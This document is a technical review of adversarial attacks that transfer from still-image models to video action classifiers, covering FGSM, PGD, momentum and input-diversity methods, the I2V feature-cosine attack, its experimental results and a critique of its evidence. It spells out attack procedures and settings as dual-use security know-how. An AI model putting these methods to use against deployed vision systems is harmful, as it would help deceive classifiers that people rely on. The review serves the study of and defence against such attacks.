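# Adversarial transfer from image models to video classifiers, and the role of temporal cues

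## Adversarial perturbations, transfer and video classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the classic case, a faint, carefully computed pattern called an adversarial perturbation is added to a photograph of a dog. A neural network then returns some other label, often with high confidence, while a person still sees the dog. A perturbation computed on one network often fools other networks too, even ones with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer, and it worries security specialists because an attacker can download a free model, compute the perturbation on it and use the result against a system whose inner workings are secret.

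Video classifiers take a short clip and label the action in it. *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported high success rates for attacks on these classifiers created using only still-image models. Researchers have since been trying to work out how effective such attacks can be when the model used to create them has never processed motion.

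The formal set-up is short. Let $x$ be the clean input, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the classifier. An untargeted attack looks for an altered input $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The second condition limits the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255 most papers set the budget ε at 16, so every colour value of every pixel may move up or down by about 6% of the range. Nothing limits how many pixels change. For a clip the same limit holds in each frame. (A targeted attack is harder: it has to produce one particular wrong label.)

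A perturbation of 16 steps on the 8-bit scale can probably show up as a texture on plain areas such as sky, although papers routinely describe such perturbations as imperceptible. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrated adversarial perturbations with a change of about one step.

### Four ways to compute a perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight size is 0.01 and each value moves by 0.01, each change adds only 0.0001 on average,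 but together they raise the sum by about 15. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train, and that this near-linearity also explains why adversarial examples transfer between architectures.

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the idea to a whole network:

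$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which grows as the model's prediction gets worse, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that increases the loss. FGSM needs only one gradient computation. Its weakness is that it follows the gradient from the clean image to the edge of the budget, where that direction may no longer increase the loss.

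The obvious repair is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every value back to within ε of the original. Two close variants share this rule. As *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) sets out, iterated FGSM (I-FGSM) starts from the clean image and uses steps so small that they cannot leave the allowed region, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point near the image and therefore needs the clipping. PGD has become the standard test for defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

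Iteration can reduce transfer, however. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, computed perturbations on Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4. FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. The iterative version, I-FGSM, fooled Inception v3 on 100% but Inception v4 on only 22.8%. They attribute this to overfitting, in which greedy steps reach a local maximum of the loss that is specific to the attacked network. The same thing happens when perturbations transfer from image models to video models. Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Using Dynamic Cues*, attacked a video transformer with perturbations from an image transformer. On one dataset, the video transformer's accuracy fell from 90.6% on clean clips to 75.5% under FGSM, but only to 85.5% under twenty-step PGD.

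Dong and colleagues' remedy was momentum. Their method, which the literature calls MI-FGSM or MIM, keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The factor μ sets how fast old gradients fade, and with μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM. Dividing each gradient by its total size keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the sum. Because directions that flip from step to step cancel in the sum and persistent ones build up, the path is steadier and less likely to end in a poor local maximum. On the same pair of networks, MIM still fooled Inception v3 every time, and its success rate on Inception v4 rose to 48.8%.

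Input diversity (DIM) makes a different change. At every step the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient. Writing $D$ for that random transformation, the usual version with momentum is

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(D(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(D(x_t), y)\|_1},$$

followed by the same sign step. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) offers a reason why this helps, and labels it a hypothesis. Networks trained on the same data may have decision boundaries of similar shape. A perturbation that survives small changes to the image would then work across a whole region near the boundary, and that region is more likely to overlap with the weak region of another network.

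An attacker can use any of these rules with several surrogates. Dong and colleagues found it best to average the networks' logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities) and attack the average. They reasoned that a direction that harms several known networks is more likely to harm an unknown one.

### Transfer between image models in 2026

More than a hundred transfer attacks on image classifiers now exist. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed them in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and reran many under one protocol, with 1,000 images, a budget of 16 and ten steps for the iterated untargeted attacks. In most tests the surrogate, the model on which the attacker computes gradients, was ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides small learned filters across the image. The table gives the share of perturbed images that each model misclassified.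 The last column is the plain average over the seven undefended models other than the surrogate, calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures. Their own averages include the surrogate, which overstates transfer.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Seven unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 28.5 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
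| MIM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 34.3 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 50.9 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.5 |

The first four rows repeat the history above and show how much harder it is to transfer an attack from a convolutional network to a transformer. The last row is surprising because OPS, a recent attack that accumulates gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, comes close to fooling every undefended model nearly every time. The attacks that Naseer and colleagues built on (FGSM, PGD, MIM and DIM) are therefore old and fairly weak. An improvement over DIM in a video experiment is an improvement over a method from 2018, and a better image attack might have done as much without motion information.

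Wang and colleagues also found that newer attacks are not always better. AI-FGTM, a later gradient attack, averaged 36.3% over all thirteen models, below the 38.3% of plain MIM. They blame weak baselines, since papers often compare a new attack with attacks from an easier category or leave out the strongest rival. They also say that many recent gains come from computing gradients on many copies of the image, and that papers should report the extra computation this takes. Some studies, they add, test perturbed images as floating-point numbers that no image file could store.

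Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, transfer much less successfully than untargeted attacks, which can cause any wrong label. L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to apply, had an average success rate of 76.4% when untargeted and 56.6% when targeted, even though the targeted version used thirty times as many steps. The targeted version almost never succeeded against an adversarially trained model, which is trained on perturbed images to resist them.

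### What the attacker knows

In black-box transfer, the attacker does not use the target model's weights, gradients or outputs. This rules out query attacks, in which the attacker sends the target thousands of inputs and studies its outputs. The term "black-box" does not specify what the attacker knows about the target's data, and the image-to-video papers that use it make different assumptions about this.

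The most generous assumption is that the attacker has the target's training data and labels. In the main protocol of Naseer and colleagues, the attacker has this access and can adapt an image model to the same task, but does not know the video model. The loss $J$ in the formulas above then contains the true action label.

Wei and colleagues assume an attacker with access to much less: the clip to be perturbed and some image models, but no label for the clip and no trained video model. Without a label, the attacker cannot compute $J(x, y)$, and the image model's own categories are little help because they name objects and animals rather than actions. The attacker instead changes the pixels to increase the difference between the image model's internal features for the clean frame and the perturbed frame. A loss based on this difference can replace $J$ in any of the update rules.

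In the strictest case, the attacker has no video data, not even the clip under attack. The attacker must use still images to prepare a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that can be added to any clip. This may be the realistic case for a live stream, where there is little time to optimise a perturbation for each clip.

Some experiments fall in between. In what Naseer and colleagues call a cross-task attack, the attacker knows neither the target's training data nor its list of labels, but can train on a different labelled video collection. A success rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of attacker achieved it. An attacker with the right labels and 240,000 clips has advantages unrelated to motion over one with a single unlabelled clip.

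### Surrogates: image models

The older surrogates are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. Wei and colleagues used AlexNet, VGG-16, SqueezeNet and ResNet-101. Their early layers respond to edges and textures, and their later layers respond to larger parts of objects.

Naseer and colleagues used vision transformers, which cut a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels on a side, and turn each patch into a vector (of 768 numbers in the base-sized models). The model then adds another vector, the class token, which does not correspond to any part of the image. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, so the class token gradually accumulates information from the whole image. A small final layer computes the label from the class token.

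Their surrogates differ in how they were made:

- DeiT learned from ImageNet pictures and their labels. It comes in three sizes, with 5, 22 and 86 million parameters (DeiT-T, DeiT-S and DeiT-B).
- DINO learned from ImageNet without labels. During training, one copy of the network learns to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy on different crops of the same picture.
- CLIP learned from a very large set of pictures with accompanying text. An image network and a text network learn together to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, and the attacker uses only the image network.

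DeiT-B, DINO and CLIP share a network design, and Naseer and colleagues conclude that they differ only in training method. That seems fair for DeiT-B and DINO. But CLIP was also trained on different data, and far more of it, so a difference between CLIP and the other two could come from the training method or the data.

### Targets: video models

Most of the target models extend convolution into time. A filter in a 3D ResNet covers a small square of pixels, as in an image network, but over several consecutive frames, so it can respond to movement. I3D is built from an image network by stretching each flat filter along the time axis and reusing the parameters learned on ImageNet. The Non-local network adds to I3D an operation that relates distant frames directly. SlowFast runs two pathways in parallel, a slow one for what the scene contains and a fast one, with finer time resolution, for how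 it moves. The Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN) combines features from several levels of the network to capture actions performed at different speeds.

Wei and colleagues attacked Non-local, SlowFast and TPN, each in two sizes. All six models used a 3D version of ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 as their backbone. One of the surrogates was the ordinary ResNet-101, so some of the unseen targets were closely similar in architecture to a surrogate.

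TimeSformer, the main target of Naseer and colleagues, is a video transformer. Eight frames of 196 patches make 1,568 vectors, so relating every patch to every other patch in the clip would take about 2.5 million pairs per layer. TimeSformer instead relates each patch first to the patches at the same position in other frames, and then to the patches in its own frame, which takes about 320,000 pairs. It therefore handles time and space in separate attention steps, which no plain image model does.

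### Datasets and two ways of counting

Studies in this literature often use the same four labelled video datasets. The table gives the accuracy Naseer and colleagues measured for three target models on clean clips, using eight frames per clip.

| Dataset | Content | TimeSformer | 3D ResNet | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 13,320 clips, 101 actions | 90.6 | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| HMDB-51 | 51 actions | 59.1 | 45.4 | 43.8 |
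| Kinetics-400 | about 240,000 clips, 400 human actions | 75.6 | 60.5 | 73.5 |
| Something-Something v2 | people handling everyday objects | 45.1 | 26.7 | 48.4 |

Something-Something v2 (SSv2) labels describe what a hand does to an object without naming the object, so movement matters more in this dataset.

The spread in clean accuracy makes results hard to compare, because papers measure attack success in two ways. Adversarial accuracy is the share of perturbed clips that the target still classifies correctly, so lower means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share that the target misclassifies, usually among clips it first got right, so higher means a stronger attack. When the success rate is limited to those clips, it does not equal 100% minus adversarial accuracy, because that difference also includes clips the target got wrong before the attack.

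Adversarial accuracy, drop in accuracy and attack success rate can rank the same two targets differently. Suppose target A classifies 90 of 100 clips correctly before an attack and 45 after it, while target B classifies 50 correctly before and 25 after. Assume also that the perturbation never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Adversarial accuracy is 45% for A and 25% for B, which makes B look weaker. Accuracy drops by 45 points for A and 25 for B, which makes A look weaker. The attack success rate, measured as the share of initially correct clips that become misclassified, is 50% for both.

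Real results show the same pattern. When Naseer and colleagues applied FGSM to an unmodified DeiT-T, TimeSformer's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 75.1% on UCF-101, and the 3D ResNet's fell from 26.7% to 14.7% on SSv2. The drops are similar, at 15.5 and 12 percentage points, but TimeSformer lost about 17% of its correct answers and the 3D ResNet lost about 45%.

Even the success rate depends on which inputs are counted. Wang and colleagues' formula counts every misclassified image in the test set, and in their benchmark the adversarially trained model shows a rate of about 40% under each of FGSM, I-FGSM and MIM. The rate is probably so similar across attacks because it includes mistakes the model also makes on clean images. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only clips that all their video models had classified correctly, one per class, but this left them with a small and perhaps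 easy sample. On UCF-101 they used 101 clips, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 2.5 points for their 400 clips from Kinetics-400 and 1.3 points for the 1,500 clips per dataset that Naseer and colleagues used. A gap of a few points between two attacks on UCF-101 may well be due to chance.

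## Why perturbations made frame by frame fool video classifiers

The Image To Video (I2V) attack by Wei and colleagues uses no temporal information. The attacker passes each frame separately through an image model trained on ImageNet and reads the output of a middle layer. The attacker then changes the frame's pixels until that output no longer resembles the output for the clean frame, puts the altered frames back in their original order, and gives the clip to the video classifier.

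### The attack step by step

The outputs of a layer are its features, a long list of numbers recording how strongly each learned pattern appears at each position in the frame. Write $g_l(x)$ for the features of frame $x$ at layer $l$. I2V compares two such lists by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, whatever their lengths. For each frame $x^i$ the attacker solves

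$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(g_l(x^i + \delta),\ g_l(x^i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

No label $y$ appears here, because the clean frame supplies the reference.

The computation for one clip runs as follows:

1. Set every value of the perturbation to 0.01/255.
2. Update it 60 times with Adam, a standard optimiser, using a step size of 0.005.
3. Clip every value to within ε of the clean frame.
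4. Repeat for the remaining frames and join the results.

The perturbation starts at a tiny constant instead of zero so that the optimizer has a gradient to follow. With no perturbation, the two feature vectors are identical and their cosine is 1. This is a smooth maximum, where the gradient is zero, so an attack that started from the clean frame would never change it. A tiny constant is enough because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, and so takes a normal step even when the gradient is small.

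The procedure clips only at the end, whereas PGD clips after every step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the starting value suggests, a step of 0.005 is about 1.3 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so 60 steps could move a value about 76 levels. The final clip reduces that to 16. Many pixel values therefore probably end up exactly at the limit, and the frame the classifier receives is not quite the one the optimiser found.

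A clip of 32 frames takes 1,920 gradient computations on the image model, though the attacker can process many frames at once.

### How a lower cosine changes the label

Wei and colleagues use the last two layers of the image model to explain the link between cosine and label. The second-to-last layer outputs a feature vector $g$, and the last layer scores each class $k$ by multiplying $g$ by a weight vector $W_k$. When the model classifies a frame correctly, $g$ usually points in roughly the same direction as $W_k$ for the correct class. Turning $g$ away from that direction lowers the correct class's score.

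This example uses a model with two features and two classes. The clean frame has the feature vector (1, 0). The correct class has weights (2, 0.5), and the other class has weights (0.5, 2). All the vectors in the table have length 1.

| Feature vector | Cosine with the clean vector | Score of correct class | Score of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
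| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The label flips once the cosine falls below about 0.71. Changing the length of the feature vector does not affect this if the last layer has no bias terms, because length scales both scores equally. This is a fair reason to attack the direction of the features and ignore their length.

However, a lower cosine does not guarantee a mistake. If the rival's weights were (0.5, −1) instead, the correct class would still win at a cosine of 0, with a score of 0.5 against −1. The attack lowers the correct class's score without promoting any particular rival. With 400 classes instead of two, almost any turn probably helps some rival.

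The lowest cosine in the example is 0 rather than −1 because the layers that Wei and colleagues attack end in a rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero. Two vectors without negative entries can't be more than 90 degrees apart, so Wei and colleagues describe the attacked features as "orthogonal" to the clean ones.

This argument concerns only the last layers of the image model, but I2V works on a middle layer and is meant to fool a different network that processes several frames together. Wei and colleagues hypothesize that image and video models compute similar features, so a perturbation that disturbs the image model's features will also disturb the video model's.

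### What the experiments found

Wei and colleagues trained their six video models from scratch on Kinetics-400 and then fine-tuned copies on UCF-101. Each clip had 32 frames, sampled consecutively for UCF-101 and at every other frame for Kinetics-400.

The baseline for I2V was dispersion reduction (DR), an earlier attack designed to transfer between vision tasks. Like I2V, DR works on the features of a middle layer and needs no label, but it minimises the standard deviation of those features, which flattens the feature map. I2V can leave a map full of strong responses, as long as they differ from the clean ones.

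The table gives attack success rates in percent. The target columns are for Kinetics-400. The averages over the six targets are calculated from Wei and colleagues' figures. The DR row uses ResNet-101, the surrogate with which DR did best on Kinetics-400.

| Attack and surrogate | NL-101 | NL-50 | SlowFast-101 | SlowFast-50 | TPN-101 | TPN-50 | Average, Kinetics-400 | Average, UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
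| DR, ResNet-101 | 25.50 | 37.25 | 49.00 | 52.25 | 41.50 | 42.75 | 41.4 | 20.3 |
| I2V, SqueezeNet | 37.75 | 51.00 | 62.50 | 60.25 | 55.50 | 58.50 | 54.3 | 38.6 |
| I2V, VGG-16 | 39.00 | 46.25 | 57.75 | 59.00 | 59.00 | 70.50 | 55.3 | 35.8 |
| I2V, AlexNet | 44.00 | 54.75 | 61.50 | 59.50 | 59.75 | 69.50 | 58.2 | 42.7 |
| I2V, ResNet-101 | 56.25 | 64.50 | 74.75 | 77.00 | 87.25 | 90.25 | 75.0 | 62.0 |
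| I2V, all four | 65.00 | 72.25 | 79.75 | 76.50 | 85.75 | 88.00 | 77.9 | 65.7 |

I2V beat DR with every surrogate, on every target and on both datasets, always by more than 14 points. The average gap over the four surrogates was about 27 points on each dataset. (Wei and colleagues put the improvement at 63.33% on UCF-101 and 42.51% on Kinetics-400. The first of these cannot be in percentage points, because no single gap on UCF-101 is that large.)

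The comparison somewhat favours I2V. Wei and colleagues ran DR with the settings they had tuned for I2V, including the choice of layer, and DR might have done better with another layer or step size. They also report no control with random noise of the same strength, which would show how many of these clips the classifiers would mislabel under any heavy texture. Even so, tuning alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large on all six targets.

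A second problem is that Wei and colleagues tuned the step size, the number of steps and the layer by measuring success on the Kinetics-400 targets. A real black-box attacker could not do this, because each measurement requires a target's outputs. The Kinetics-400 figures are therefore probably a little too high. The tuning should affect the UCF-101 figures less, but it should still affect them somewhat because the UCF-101 targets are fine-tuned copies of the same networks.

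Four layer depths were tried in each image model, from near the input to near the output, and the second or third always worked best. A plausible explanation is that the earliest features are so close to the pixels that later layers can compensate for the change, while the latest features are specific to ImageNet's categories, which a video model doesn't use. Middle features describe textures and parts of objects, which an action classifier also needs.

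### Why some targets fall more easily

With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the success rate on Kinetics-400 ranged from 56.25% against NL-101 to 90.25% against TPN-50. Which architectures were most robust depended on the dataset. NL-101 was the hardest target on Kinetics-400 for every surrogate, but on UCF-101 the two Non-local networks were among the easiest, and the attack from all four surrogates had its highest success rate, 76.23%, against NL-50. The hardest target on UCF-101 for AlexNet, SqueezeNet and VGG-16 was TPN-101, with success rates between 21.78% and 28.71%.

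The architectures were the same in both cases, but the training data, clips and frame spacing differed, so how easily a target model is fooled does not depend on its architecture alone.

Neither high clean accuracy nor a design built around motion seems to have protected the target models. TPN-101, built to capture actions at different speeds, had the highest clean accuracy of the six models on Kinetics-400, at 79.70%, but perturbations computed without any motion information fooled it on 87.25% of clips.

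ResNet-101 was by far the best single surrogate. Wei and colleagues suggest that its features resemble those of the 3D ResNets inside the targets more closely than the other image models' features do. This resemblance evidently does not depend on matching depth, because on Kinetics-400 the perturbations from ResNet-101 worked better against the 50-layer version of each target than against the 101-layer version. Because every target contains a 3D ResNet, we cannot tell from this experiment whether ResNet-101 is a good surrogate for video models in general or only for those built on ResNets.

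### Several surrogates at once

Averaging the surrogates' logits, as Dong and colleagues did for image classifiers, would not help here, because those logits refer to ImageNet categories. The ensemble version, ENS-I2V, adds up the cosines instead:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos\big(g_l^n(x^i + \delta),\ g_l^n(x^i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $g_l^n$ gives the chosen features of the $n$-th image model. With all four surrogates the average success rate reached 77.88% on Kinetics-400 and 65.68% on UCF-101. These are the figures in the paper's abstract, which attributes them to I2V without mentioning that they come from the ensemble.

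The ensemble outperforms ResNet-101 alone by only 2.9 points on Kinetics-400 and 3.6 on UCF-101, and it requires four times as many gradient computations. The difference also varies by target model. On Kinetics-400, the ensemble gained 8.75 points against NL-101 but lost 2.25 against TPN-50. On UCF-101, it gained 15.84 points against NL-50 but lost 8.91 against TPN-101. The losses suggest that the weaker surrogates sometimes change the perturbation's direction when it was already effective.

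Equal weighting is a likely problem. Each cosine counts the same in the sum, but a surrogate whose features change sharply with the pixels dominates the gradient, whether or not it resembles the target. Wei and colleagues later published a version of the attack that weights the surrogates adaptively (*IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, 2024).

In the earlier results, an attacker who could pick the better of the equal-weight ensemble and ResNet-101 alone for each target would raise the average only from 77.9% to 78.6% on Kinetics-400 and from 65.7% to 67.2% on UCF-101. A large gain would require weights that beat both options, and the attacker would have to choose them without seeing the target's outputs.

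### Do image and video models share features?

Wei and colleagues took the hypothesis that image and video models share features partly from earlier work on query attacks, in which initial perturbations generated with ImageNet models reduced the number of queries needed to fool a video model. *Cross-Modal Transferable Image-to-Video Attack on Video Quality Metrics* has since extended this premise from models that label actions to models that score how good a video looks.

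The direct evidence begins with a comparison by Wei and colleagues, who averaged the features that each network computed for 400 Kinetics-400 clips and measured the cosine between each image model's features and each video model's. For the second to fourth blocks of the video models, they report in their supplement values between 0.07 and 0.38 on clean clips, and describe the features as similar "to a certain extent".

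Even that may be too generous, because unrelated networks would be expected to have a positive cosine too. Features after a rectifier have no negative entries, so the products summed in the cosine cannot cancel. For example, two long vectors of independent random numbers from a zero-mean normal distribution have a cosine of about $1/\pi$, or 0.32, once their negative entries are set to zero. Real features are not normally distributed, and sparser ones would give a lower value, so 0.32 is not the right baseline for these networks. But cosines of 0.07 to 0.38 mean little without a baseline, which could be measured by shuffling the channels of one network and computing the cosine again.

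The order of the channels causes a related problem. Two networks trained separately may learn the same pattern but store it in different channels, and a cosine compares channels by position. It can therefore understate the resemblance between the networks as well as overstate it.

If the cosines captured what makes transfer work, image models with more similar features should make better surrogates. This holds for ResNet-101, which has the highest average cosine over the nine comparisons in the supplement (0.26), but not for the rest. SqueezeNet has the second-highest average, 0.19, but was the weakest surrogate on Kinetics-400. AlexNet has the lowest average, 0.12, but was the second-best surrogate on both datasets.

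Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on clips attacked with FGSM and the basic iterative method (I-FGSM), computing the perturbations on the video models. The cosines barely changed. The highest clean value in the second block, for example, stayed at 0.35 under both attacks. They conclude that perturbations leave the similarity between the two feature spaces intact. But the cosines would be just as stable if they mostly reflected general properties such as sparsity, which a small perturbation hardly alters.

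A further test ran in the opposite direction, from video to image. Perturbations computed on the video model NL-101 changed the average strength of the 2,048 channels near its end and of the corresponding channels in the image model ResNet-101. Both kinds of network therefore react to the same perturbation, but it is harder to say whether they react in the same way, since blur or heavy noise would presumably shift the channels of both too.

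### What a correlation between falling curves can prove

At each of the attack's 60 steps, Wei and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features, both in the image model under attack and in a video model the attack never used. Both similarities fell as the attack ran. The correlation between them was 0.92 to 0.99 for SlowFast-101 and 0.95 to 0.99 for TPN-101, depending on the image model, and close to 1 for NL-101. They interpreted this as a stable linear relationship and as experimental support for the shared-feature hypothesis.

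A high correlation is nearly guaranteed here. The perturbation starts near zero and grows, so the features of any network that receives it will drift further from their clean values. Two curves that both fall steadily correlate strongly whatever their cause. For example, a straight line falling from 1 to 0 and an unrelated exponential curve that loses 95% of its height over the same interval have a correlation of about 0.94, which is within the reported range.

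Correlation also doesn't measure how far the cosine falls. Suppose the cosine in the image model drops from 1 to 0.1, while the cosine in the video model always equals 0.95 plus 0.05 times that value. The correlation is exactly 1, but the cosine in the video model drops only to 0.955, perhaps too little to change any label.

Two other tests would be better. One could let random noise grow over 60 steps and see whether its curves correlate any less. One could also compare across clips instead of steps, to see whether the clips whose image features turned furthest are also those whose video features turned furthest. A growing perturbation would not automatically produce that second correlation.

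The success rates are stronger evidence than any of these feature measurements. DR and I2V used the same surrogates, layers and budget, and both damaged the image model's features, yet I2V fooled far more of the video models. If any disturbance of the middle features were enough, the gap should have been much smaller. Something specific in the direction of I2V's change carries over to networks trained on other data. This supports a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which convolutional image and video networks share some weaknesses in how they process appearance but need not have similar feature spaces overall.

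### From single frames to a clip

The perturbations survive when the video model combines frames, and this still needs explaining. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), who include three of I2V's four authors, concede in *ReToMe-VA* that I2V treats a clip as an "orderless image set". Shuffling the frames before the attack would not change the perturbation each frame receives.

A little arithmetic on the first layer of a 3D network shows why this need not hurt the attack. A filter covering three frames multiplies each frame by its own set of weights and adds the results. The perturbation therefore contributes

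$$w_{-1} * \delta^{t-1} + w_0 * \delta^{t} + w_1 * \delta^{t+1},$$

where $w_k$ holds the weights for one frame and $*$ stands for sliding them across it. If the three perturbations are the same pattern $\delta$, the sum becomes $(w_{-1} + w_0 + w_1) * \delta$. This is what a flat filter from an image model would compute, and a filter that averages the frames passes the pattern on at full strength. If the three patterns were unrelated, averaging would shrink their typical size to about 58%.

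I2V is probably closer to the first case when a video has little motion. The procedure is deterministic, so identical frames receive identical perturbations, and neighbouring frames in such a video are nearly identical.

A filter that responds only to change, with weights of −1, 0 and 1 for the three frames, subtracts the earlier frame from the later one. A perturbation that is the same in all three frames therefore cancels completely. It would still corrupt what the target computes about appearance, but it would not affect this part of the target's motion signal.

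But the patterns may also differ from frame to frame. Gao and colleagues, whose attack alters frames through an image generator, warn that optimising each frame separately tends to push neighbouring frames in different directions and makes the motion discontinuous. Such perturbations flicker, and a filter that responds to change would respond to the flicker as if it were motion. An attack computed without temporal information could therefore still disturb a target's temporal features by accident. Copying the first frame's perturbation onto all the others would remove the flicker, and the resulting change in success rate would show how much the flicker had contributed.

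## What a model of still images misses about motion

I2V minimises a sum with one term per frame. If $\ell_t(\delta^t)$ is the cosine between the clean and perturbed features of frame $t$, the loss for a clip of $T$ frames and its derivatives are

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\delta^t), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta^t} = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \delta^t}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \delta^s\, \partial \delta^t} = 0 \ \text{ for } s \neq t .$$

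An attack that uses an image model computes each frame's gradient separately, so the gradient for frame 5 would be the same even if frames 4 and 6 came from a different video. The attack therefore does not control how the perturbation changes from one frame to the next.

Averaging the frames' scores before computing the loss does not make the loss depend on frame order. The gradient for one frame then depends on the other frames, but only through their average score, which is the same in any order. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses this property to build a classifier that has no access to temporal information.

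A video model's filters can depend on the order of frames. If a filter subtracts the first frame from the last, any loss computed from its output gives those two frames gradients of opposite sign, so a sign step that raises a pixel's value in one frame lowers it in the other. An attacker who uses a video model as the surrogate gets this coordination between frames without extra work.

### What the perturbation does to the difference between frames

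The change from one perturbed frame to the next is

$$(x^{t+1} + \delta^{t+1}) - (x^t + \delta^t) = (x^{t+1} - x^t) + (\delta^{t+1} - \delta^t).$$

The last bracket is the perturbation's whole effect on the frame difference. It is zero if all frames share one perturbation, and it can reach 2ε per pixel value, or 32 levels at the usual budget, if neighbouring frames are perturbed in opposite directions.

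The table follows one pixel that brightens steadily over three frames, with ε = 16.

| Perturbation | Pixel values | Neighbour differences | Last minus first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100, 110, 120 | +10, +10 | +20 | 110 |
| +16, +16, +16 | 116, 126, 136 | +10, +10 | +20 | 126 |
| +16, 0, −16 | 116, 110, 104 | −6, −6 | −12 | 110 |
| +16, −16, +16 | 116, 94, 136 | −22, +42 | +20 | 115.3 |

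The shared perturbation shifts the average by the full budget but does not change the motion. The coordinated perturbation turns brightening into darkening without changing the average. The flicker in the last row distorts the differences between neighbouring frames, but a filter that compares only the first and last frames would not respond to it.

Changes to appearance and motion count toward the same perturbation limit, $\epsilon$. If the perturbations of two neighbouring frames are $m - h$ and $m + h$, then $m$ is the part they share and $2h$ is the change between them. The larger of the two has size $|m| + |h|$, so the limit requires $|m| + |h| \le \epsilon$ at every pixel. An attack that uses the whole limit to reverse motion therefore cannot change appearance. Adding motion to an attack is worthwhile only if the target depends on motion enough to make up for the smaller change in appearance.

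Accidental flicker can change the differences between frames a lot without changing them in a direction that has much effect on a motion detector. Suppose a linear detector puts weights of equal magnitude on the differences between two frames of 150,528 values each. If every value moved by +ε or −ε at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical effect on the detector would be about 1/550 of what a coordinated perturbation achieves. The true ratio should be higher, because real perturbations are not random and image features probably overlap with motion features.

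Naseer and colleagues start by arguing that image models lack the temporal cues an attack needs to transfer to video models. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much the target models use motion.

### Freezing a clip

Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, tested C3D, an early 3D convolutional network that takes 16 frames at a time. When they replaced a clip with 16 copies of one of its frames, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF-101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. These drops could be read as the contribution of motion to accuracy.

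They argued that this overstates the role of motion, because a frozen clip is unlike the network's training data and may leave out the one frame in which the action is recognisable. To address the first problem, they trained a generator, without class labels, to turn a single frame into a 16-frame clip that reproduces the features C3D computes for real clips. For the second, they tried several candidate frames and kept the one that gave C3D's most confident prediction. With both corrections, the gap shrank to 6 points on UCF-101 and 5 on Kinetics. The loss was under one point for about 40% of the UCF-101 classes and 35% of the Kinetics classes.

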